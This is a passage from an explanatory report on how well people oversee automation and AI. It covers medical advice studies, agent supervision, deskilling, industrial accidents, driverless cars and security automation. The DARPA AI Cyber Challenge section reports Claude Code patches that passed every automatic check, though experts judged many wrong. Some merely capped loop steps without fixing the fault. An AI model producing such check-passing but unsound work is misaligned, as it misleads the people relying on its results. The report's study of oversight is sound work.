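The doctors who received correct advice scored 85% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73%. After adjusting for differences between the doctors and cases, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their training evidently wasn't enough to protect them from wrong advice, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about older automation. But the study had no group without AI and made half the advice in one group wrong, so it measures the harm of bad advice and can't show whether doctors are better off with the tool overall.

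People may also fail to get good advice out of a capable model. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues had about 1,300 members of the British public assess medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. They often left out information the model needed, or failed to pick the right suggestion from its answers. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this problem. Newer models may ask better questions.

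AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as booking a flight in several steps, so their supervisors have more to check than a single answer. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. People and the agent worked well together if the plan was good and people stepped in where the agent needed them. But people also trusted plausible plans that were wrong. The tasks were simulated, so approving a bad payment did not lose anyone real money.

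A better record of what the agent did doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested ways of showing people the steps taken by an agent that operates a computer. Their new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their verdicts, but barely improved accuracy. A company that measured only its reviewers' speed and confidence would conclude that its oversight had improved.

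These studies mostly used short tasks with a correct answer that the researchers already knew. Very few experiments have studied people who supervise agents working for hours on unfamiliar problems, where no one knows the correct answer in advance.

### Losing skills and never acquiring them

All of these people still had the skills they brought to the experiment. Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice, takes longer to appear. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for it among Polish doctors and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025 as *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Their study was observational, so they compared existing records instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI.

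Four centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

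The doctors may have stopped searching as carefully because they had got used to the machine pointing things out. But the number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so they may have been more rushed. In the examinations with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also less than before. If lost skill were the only cause, one would expect detection to stay up while the AI was running. The study is a serious warning, but it can't establish that AI caused the decline. A trial could establish whether it did by randomly assigning some doctors to keep working without AI.

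People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment at Anthropic, a company that sells AI models. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and half of them could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

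The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The programmers with AI had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more, while those who let it write the code scored below 40%. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked for more explanations. The quiz also came straight after a short session, so it can't show whether programmers who use AI every day would catch up later, or whether they will still need the knowledge.

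### Whether high-stakes tools must be better than people

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued from older research that people grow complacent about tools that work nearly all the time, and that neither training nor a second supervisor reliably prevents this. They concluded that, for high-stakes decisions, an organisation should generally use a tool only if it is clearly better than a proficient person at the part of the work it takes over. They also recommended splitting decisions so that machines and people each do what they are better at.

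Their main example of splitting decisions between a program and staff was New Zealand's accident insurer, which handles about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. It planned to let a program accept simple claims but not reject any, and to send doubtful claims to staff. The worst mistake the program could make was to pay a claim it shouldn't have, so nobody had to watch it constantly to protect claimants from a wrongful refusal.

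The rule is sound as a precaution because it doesn't rely on the supervisor. Suppose a person makes 20 harmful mistakes in 1,000 decisions and a program makes 5. Using the program is safer even if the supervisor catches none of its mistakes. If the program makes 25, using it is safer only if the supervisor catches more than 5 of them, and the experiments on missed failures and faulty advice give little reason to expect that.

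But the rule would exclude some useful tools, such as the AI that helped people identify birds better even though it was worse at the task than they were. Zerilli and colleagues allow exceptions for tools that have information people lack, and argue that an obviously imperfect tool keeps its users alert. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on the second claim, since people also missed failures when a program's reliability stayed low. An organisation with a mediocre tool should test how its staff perform with and without it instead of assuming that they will be careful.

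Vaccaro and colleagues' results raise a different problem for tools that pass the test. In the hotel study, people lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right, whereas Zerilli and colleagues worried that people would follow a good tool too readily. Once a tool is clearly better at a task, asking a person to approve each decision can make the results worse. The person's time may be better spent on cases the tool can't handle, or on checking its decisions for patterns such as discrimination, since a tool can be more accurate than people on average and still treat one group unfairly.

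The comparison also has to include the days when the tool is unavailable. Suppose a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they have AI and in 32% with it, but in only 22.4% when it is switched off, as in the Polish records. The clinic finds more adenomas overall unless the AI is off for more than 37.5% of examinations. Patients examined when it is off are still less likely to have an adenoma found than before the clinic bought it, unless the doctors have kept up their unaided skills.

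## Operating records and accident reports from industrial automation

Factories, airlines and power grids keep records over years of service, where mistakes lose money or kill people. The best-documented gain from AI in industrial control comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials has let a machine-learning program run part of a distillation column for more than four years.

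### Reinforcement learning at ENEOS Materials

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional controllers couldn't balance these goals, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

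ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa replaced these adjustments with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a score which ones work best. Trial and error on a real column could spoil the product or damage equipment, so engineers trained the program in a simulator built from plant data. They checked its behaviour against their own knowledge of the process. If they couldn't explain what it did, or its energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

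For the next six months the program only made recommendations, which operators reviewed before typing the ones they accepted into the control system. ENEOS then let the program move the valves directly, and it ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. In a joint announcement with ENEOS, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the program used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this figure refers to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. If that was, for example, a tenth of all the steam the plant used, the plant's total steam use fell by 4%.

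ENEOS uses fixed rules to limit what the program can do, has kept the plant's existing alarms and automatic safety devices working, and lets operators switch the AI off and return to conventional control. The process also changes slowly enough for operators to take over, since they used to adjust it only every 15 minutes.

All these figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa, which sells the technology, sponsored Control Global's article. Neither company compared the column with a similar one under manual control over the same period, so other changes at the plant may have contributed to the saving.

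A record without failures also proves less than it seems to. If the chance of a failure is p every day, the chance of getting through n days without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in 35 days falls below 5% once the daily probability of failure, p, exceeds about 8%. The first test could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about one every 12 days. Four years without a failure would rule out a rate above about one every 16 months. That is adequate if a failure would spoil butadiene, but not if it could kill people.

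The ENEOS record is still decent evidence that AI can widen control over a narrow, slow process with a clear goal. It doesn't show whether the plant's staff will be able to run the column by hand in ten years. Masataka Masutani, a division director at ENEOS, mentioned the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems. The program makes up for their absence but also removes the practice their successors would have learned from.

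### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later part of the refinery exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces the explosion to a valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel that had no other outlet. The liquid overflowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which wasn't designed for it. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited 110 metres away.

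In its full investigation report of 1997, HSE counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If the two operators on duty had shared them equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond.

The sensing part of the control loop failed. As at Three Mile Island, an indicator misled the operators about a valve, and no screen gave them an overview of the process that might have exposed the error. If a screen had shown 60 tonnes an hour entering the vessel and nothing leaving it, they could have concluded that the vessel was filling, whatever the valve indicator showed. They could also have shut the unit down. HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures, along with poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed.

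The refinery's control system didn't use AI. A modern program could help by grouping 275 alarms under a few likely causes, but if it also relied on the valve indicator, it might rank the most important alarms last. The alarm count is reliable because the control system logged it, but it doesn't show whether the operators would have found the stuck valve if they had received only ten alarms.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

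Automation can also act on a false reading and then counteract a person's attempts to correct it. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 report that the Lion Air aircraft's sensor was wrong by 21 degrees because a repair shop had calibrated it badly. MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. When the captain corrected this with a switch on his control column, MCAS waited five seconds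 and started again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to his co-pilot, who lost control of the aircraft.

MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not AI. It acted on data from a faulty sensor, but the pilots also did not understand how the aircraft would behave, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual. They could have stopped it with two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely.

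Some pilots therefore blamed the crash on poor training. The earlier crew's success gives this some support, although a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them. The Ethiopian crash is harder to explain this way. By then Boeing had told airlines about the switches, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

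According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing had found in its own analysis that a delay of more than ten seconds in responding to MCAS could be catastrophic. US regulators assumed in their certification guidelines that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for not testing how pilots would react to MCAS while a faulty sensor was also setting off several other warnings. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

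### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage in Spain's grid rose faster than operators and automatic equipment could control it. The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Too much reactive power raises the voltage. Generators can absorb some of it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that Spanish operators connect and disconnect by hand.

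ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European association of grid operators, reconstructs the blackout. Shortly before it, power in the grid had begun to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that stopped the oscillations but reduced the power on some lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and nobody could connect the rest in time.

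At 12:32:57, plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts in Badajoz followed 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in five provinces a second after that. Spain had lost 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds. The plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. An automatic defence plan cut off customers to save the system, but it couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

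The control loop failed mainly at intervention. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the reactors gave operators more intrinsic variety than effective variety, because nobody could connect the remaining ones fast enough. Once the plants began to disconnect, operators could do almost nothing by hand. They could have reconnected more reactors in the minutes before, but that is easier to see in hindsight, since they had disconnected them for a good reason.

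ENTSO-E's panel found that several factors combined to cause the blackout, and it doesn't name AI as one of them. One factor was the slow manual switching of the reactors. Spain also allowed voltages close to the level at which plants disconnect, and its conventional generators didn't help effectively to control the voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. The panel recommends faster voltage control using existing technology. That recommendation supports more automation, but the devices that disconnected the plants were also automatic, and many of their settings didn't meet the rules or the needs of the grid. Each device protected its own plant, and together they helped bring down the system, which is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident.

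The panel's timeline is strong evidence because it combines records from many organisations. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel had 49 members and was led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout did not affect. But Spain's grid operator was represented, and the panel avoided assigning liability.

### Driverless cars waiting for permission

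Another power cut exposed a different problem, in which an automated system stopped because it sent people too many requests for help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the scale of the outage for the gridlock across the city. In a passage quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, the company added that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

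A backlog like this can grow quickly from a small shortfall. Suppose remote workers can answer 80 requests a minute and cars send 100. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 15 minutes. The formula for how many machines one person can supervise doesn't account for this, because it assumes that machines need help one at a time. Stopped cars can also block other cars, as Stanford CIS points out, and those may then need help too.

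The stalled Waymo cars also affected emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for police and fire crews 31 times, and that one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 cars stopped working.

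AI software drives the cars, but the deciding part of the loop failed mainly because too few people were available to approve the software's decisions. In Fortune, Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, called it an operational management failure. A remote worker could only answer faster, but Waymo's managers could have told the cars to pull over and park before the backlog built up. They eventually did this, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

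Waymo's remedy was to reduce the human role. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the Waymo manager Chinmay Jain says the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars don't need to request help at dark traffic lights. People now make one decision for the fleet instead of thousands for individual cars. Whether this is safe depends on how often remote workers had corrected a car's mistake. The count of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how often this happened, because it doesn't separate cars that crossed without help from cars that had it.

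### Guidance from nine security agencies

Most industrial companies have little experience of their own with AI. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and traffic lights.

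The agencies warn that AI usually makes a system more complex, which makes faults harder to trace. They also warn that it can tie actions more tightly together, raising the risk of cascading failures. Operators who depend on AI may overlook what it misses and lose the skills they need when it fails, a concern that fits the laboratory findings on skill. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

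False alarms also distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. The agencies advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a program checks a generator once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, and the generator develops two faults. If the program detects both but also raises an alarm in 1% of the other hours, it produces about 88 false alarms. Only one alarm in 45 is real, even though the program is right about 99% of the time. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms will usually be right to do so, but will miss the two real faults.

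The main safeguards are to keep a person involved in critical decisions and to limit how far AI controls equipment without one. Companies should also test AI away from the live plant, log its decisions, and train staff to check its output against other sensors. They should set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or manual operation, and insist that suppliers let them switch AI features off.

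ENEOS followed much of this approach years before the agencies published it. Its six months of manual entry kept people in the loop while they learned how the program behaved, and its off switch returned the column to a conventional system that still worked. But asking for human approval can itself cause a failure when many requests arrive at once, as it did with San Francisco's stalled cars. In the Iberian blackout, a person in the loop would have been too slow. For fast processes, returning to ordinary automation is the better safeguard, provided that somebody has tested it under the same conditions.

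The guidance is voluntary and based on expert judgement. It includes no estimate of how often AI fails in industrial plants or how much the safeguards reduce failures. BP and several companies that sell security products contributed to it, which may help explain why it favours careful adoption with extra security over avoiding AI.

### Accidents that nobody counts

The four failures are better documented than most successes because officials investigate accidents but rarely investigate a refinery where an operator noticed a stuck valve in time. Investigators did study the flight on which the crew saved the Lion Air aircraft, but only because it crashed the next day. The captain of the earlier flight hadn't mentioned in his maintenance report that he had used the switches to stop the tail from moving, so the crew on the fatal flight couldn't learn from his success.

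Accident reports leave out the accidents a system prevents, so they can make a useful system look dangerous. Suppose a group of plants would have ten accidents in a decade without AI. They install an AI system that prevents eight of these but causes one new accident. Investigators then write three reports and blame AI in one of them. A reader could conclude that AI causes a third of all accidents, although the number of accidents has fallen by 70%.

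Company records are biased in the other direction. ENEOS and Yokogawa had good reason to announce a test that worked, while a company that abandons a disappointing trial usually has no reason to publicise it. If 20 plants try similar programs and only the best three publish their results, the published average is a poor guide to what the next plant should expect.

One way to correct both biases is to estimate a failure rate from all hours in service. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate depended on assumptions about how often sensors would fail and how well pilots would respond, but it was a better measure of the danger than a single accident report. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and an Ethiopian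 Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the Lion Air crash.

A similar estimate for AI in industrial plants would need the number of hours each system has run, how often operators or fixed limits overrode it, and how often those overrides were correct. Companies can record all of this automatically, but a regulator would probably have to require them to share it, because the companies with the worst records have the least reason to do so.

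## Operating records and incident reports from network security

Computer networks log almost everything that happens on them, so their defenders have far more data than the operators of a refinery. Networks are still hard for people to control because an attacker, unlike a storm that threatens a reservoir, deliberately looks for a disturbance that the defender lacks the requisite variety to counter. Attacks can also move faster than people can respond, and the defence is itself software with wide powers over the machines it protects.

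### More alerts than people can read

Security software raises an alert when it detects suspicious activity, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. Analysts then decide whether the activity is an attack. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of using AI for this work, the median organisation gets roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest get nearly 1,000, though some reports put the figure well above 10,000. These counts are hard to compare because there is no standard benchmark and an organisation can multiply its alerts by making its software more sensitive.

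If an analyst needs 10 minutes for each alert, 1,000 alerts take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about one alert in 10,000 was related to a real attack. An analyst there who read 48 alerts a shift could work 208 shifts before seeing an alert related to a real attack.

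Sudden surges in alerts do more harm than the average daily volume, according to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), because analysts can miss a real attack in the backlog. Attackers can cause a surge on purpose. *The AI Family* (2022), by De Nobrega and Rutkowski, warns that attackers try to confuse and overload their targets. It predicts that defenders who face attacks at machine speed will have little choice but to give their own systems more autonomy.

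Independent figures on how fast organisations respond are scarce. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes using AI agents to sort alerts, quotes 241 days to identify and contain a breach, but the figure comes from IBM, which sells security services. Public records give a better idea of how much time defenders have. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws added within 90 days of their public record appearing, the median was added after 2 to 5 days, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software flaws. A company that installs updates once a month will often be too late to fix such flaws before attackers use them.

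### Automated detection and containment

Software can screen alerts before analysts read them. *CORTEX* describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past decisions, closing harmless alerts and passing on critical ones. The paper reports that such systems have cut workloads while missing few attacks. Suppose a filter passes on 99% of real attacks and 1% of harmless alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts that include one attack, analysts would get about 101. At ten minutes per alert, they could read these in 17 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

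That would be a large gain in sensing, but about 100 of the 101 alerts would still be false. A filter trained on past decisions can also fail on a new kind of attack, and attackers have a strong incentive to try one.

In containment, the software also acts, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network. When it only warns, staff have to stop the attack themselves. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that during the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, the company's security software detected the intruders' malware and raised alerts, but staff didn't act on them in time, and the intruders stole the details of 40 million payment cards. Two people who had audited the software's performance said the security team had switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically.

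Switching off automatic containment may have been reasonable. If the filter in the example disconnected every computer it flagged, it would cut off 100 innocent colleagues to stop one intruder. That may be acceptable for office laptops, which staff can reconnect in minutes, but not for the computers that run an intensive care ward. Automatic containment therefore widens control most where a wrong action is easy to reverse.

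### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Defenders can also repair flaws before attackers exploit them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much of this work software could do alone in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams searched widely used open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

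DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, which is easy to mistake for the price of repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task could be any scored success, including proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on somebody else's report. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, so the cost per planted flaw repaired was:

$359,000 ÷ 43 ≈ $8,300

This figure overstates what one team would pay, since the seven teams often worked on the same flaws and also found some that nobody had planted. But it is a better guide to the cost of repairs than $152.

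Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), another review with that title, examined the systems' code and records. By their count, the systems found 25 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 12 of them. DARPA had first counted 18 flaws and 11 patches. They also found that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. Another system ran out of memory and produced only proofs of the same flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Fuzzing, an established technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find about half of the planted flaws.

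The patches were less dependable than the totals suggest. Even the more accurate systems got 16 to 21% of patches wrong in ways that matter to users. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, patch the same flaws. Experts read the 53 of its patches that passed every automatic check and found 20 of them wrong. Some patches by such agents stopped an endless loop by capping the number of steps, without repairing the fault that caused it.

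Claude Code's patches cost about $120 to generate, or just over $2 for each one that passed the checks. Checking them took a person-week, or roughly 45 minutes each. AI has made patches very cheap to generate, but someone who understands the program still has to decide which ones to trust.

These results are probably more trustworthy than a vendor's, because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were and the teams competed under the same rules. However, several of Zhang's co-authors belonged to the winning team, and others had helped run the contest. The contest also predates the 2026 models, which are much better at this work.

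### Whether repairs keep up with discoveries

AI has since increased the number of flaws that people must handle. FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected about 66,000 publicly recorded flaws in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). By late July, the US national database already held more than 45,000 for the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Business Report's *AI is uncovering software security flaws at a record pace* (2026), citing Bloomberg. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 80,000. Part of the rise comes from record-keeping organisations adding old flaws.

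Well-staffed companies have kept up so far. Mozilla used AI to find 271 bugs in its Firefox browser and fixed them for a single release. Google's Chrome team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026, according to *SoK*. When a report named an AI system as the finder, the team fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days. These fixes may have been faster because the reports were better or because the flaws were simpler.

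Repair times across the industry have barely changed. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports of security flaws to software makers and gives the companies 120 days to respond. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The deadline partly explains this, since companies tend to finish just before it. The median also leaves out flaws that nobody fixed.

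Volunteers who maintain free software are in a worse position. *SoK* found that outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports sent to them in bulk. One recent effort, Patch the Planet, sent 2,118 reports and got 506 fixes, or 24%. The share was just as low before language models existed, so AI didn't cause the problem, but it can make it worse. If maintainers fix 24% of 1,000 reports, 760 stay open. If AI doubles the number of reports and the rate stays the same, maintainers fix twice as many flaws, but 1,520 reports stay open.

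After a developer writes a fix, users still have to receive it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to search for flaws. Distributors of the Linux operating system, whose security teams had no access to the model, shipped fixes for these flaws as quickly as before, in a median of one day. This is evidence against a bottleneck in distribution, but it doesn't rule out delays in writing the fixes.

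*X.js* (2026) examined security notices for a large collection of software packages that run on Node.js, a system for building web services. The share of notices without a recorded patch fell from 44% in 2021 to 6% in 2026. Much of this improvement must have causes other than AI, because developers disclosed using AI for only 12 of the 245 patches measured for 2026, though they may have used it for others without saying so.

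FIRST's forecasters say that most of the new flaws pose no threat. Attackers use only a small share of flaws, and the number that companies have to patch urgently has stayed flat. The forecasters consider people the bottleneck, and Help Net Security notes that a dip in published flaws often means that staff were ill or on holiday.

Owners of critical infrastructure may not benefit from better repairs for years. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that DARPA's finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March. But Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure operators. Many operators run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test and may be impossible to install.

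### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Software that defends a computer needs powerful access to it, and a mistake in that software can do more damage than most attacks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches for intruders. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Falcon includes AI, but the update that failed was a set of fixed matching rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through these steps:

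1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new kind of rule. The definition of the rule listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The company's tests missed the mismatch because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never had to look there. The first four rules it sent to customers worked for the same reason.
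3. On 19 July it released a rule that did require a particular value in the 21st place. An automatic checker approved the rule because it also assumed that the program would supply 21 values.
4. CrowdStrike sent the rule out without a staged release, in which a small group of computers gets an update first.
5. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices by then. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals.

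Withdrawing the file didn't help computers that kept crashing on startup before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Some machines recovered after a restart, but if even a tenth of the affected machines needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, that would be more than 200,000 hours of work. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, and about 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

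CrowdStrike controlled the update but lost control of the machines the update disabled, because it could no longer reach them. A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million devices that crashed and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since adopted staged releases and lets customers choose when they receive such updates.

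But a staged release delays protection, and CrowdStrike sent these rules quickly so that customers could detect new attacks. A short wait is clearly worth it for an update that can crash the kernel. The case for waiting is less clear when an update can do little harm and blocks an attack already under way.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out databases and servers, which other companies often build their services on. On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's automation deleted the network address that programs look up before connecting to DynamoDB, one of its main databases, in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* doesn't attribute the failure to AI or an attack.

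One part of the automation drew up plans that listed which machines should answer requests. Three copies of another part, called Enactors, put the plans into effect, so that the service could survive losing one. Each Enactor began by checking that its plan was newer than the one in use. That night one of them ran unusually slowly. While it was still working, a second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was by then out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan in its clean-up, which left the database's address empty.

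Each component had worked as intended. The extra copies that protected the service from a breakdown also made the clash possible, as one would expect from Perrow's account of safety devices. The deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the address at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

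The outage lasted another 12 hours because other systems depended on the database. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database returned, this system tried to reconnect to all of them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines.

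Another automatic safeguard then made things worse by taking working capacity out of service. New servers were joining before their network connections were ready, so health checks kept failing even where the equipment was sound. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which returned the healthy machines to use. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it started. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure had also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

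One empty record caused a long outage because the services were tightly coupled. People recovered the system because they could do things the automation couldn't, such as decide to ignore a safety check that was giving false results. But they had no fallback, so they had to improvise. AWS switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault, and said it would build tests of how its server management system recovers.

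Company reviews are imperfect evidence because the company decides what to publish and has customers to reassure. But both companies admitted faults in their own designs and gave enough detail for outside engineers to judge the explanation. Like other accident reports, the two reviews leave out the failures that the same automation prevented. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of address records for DynamoDB alone, and it could not run the service if people replaced the automation.

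### What AI changes for attackers

Attackers can use AI to find flaws too. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests what new models could do for them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that the newest models were outperforming the earlier trend on the institute's cyber tasks. The institute also analysed tests by METR, an American research organisation that rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling about every 4.2 months, which is about sevenfold growth in a year.

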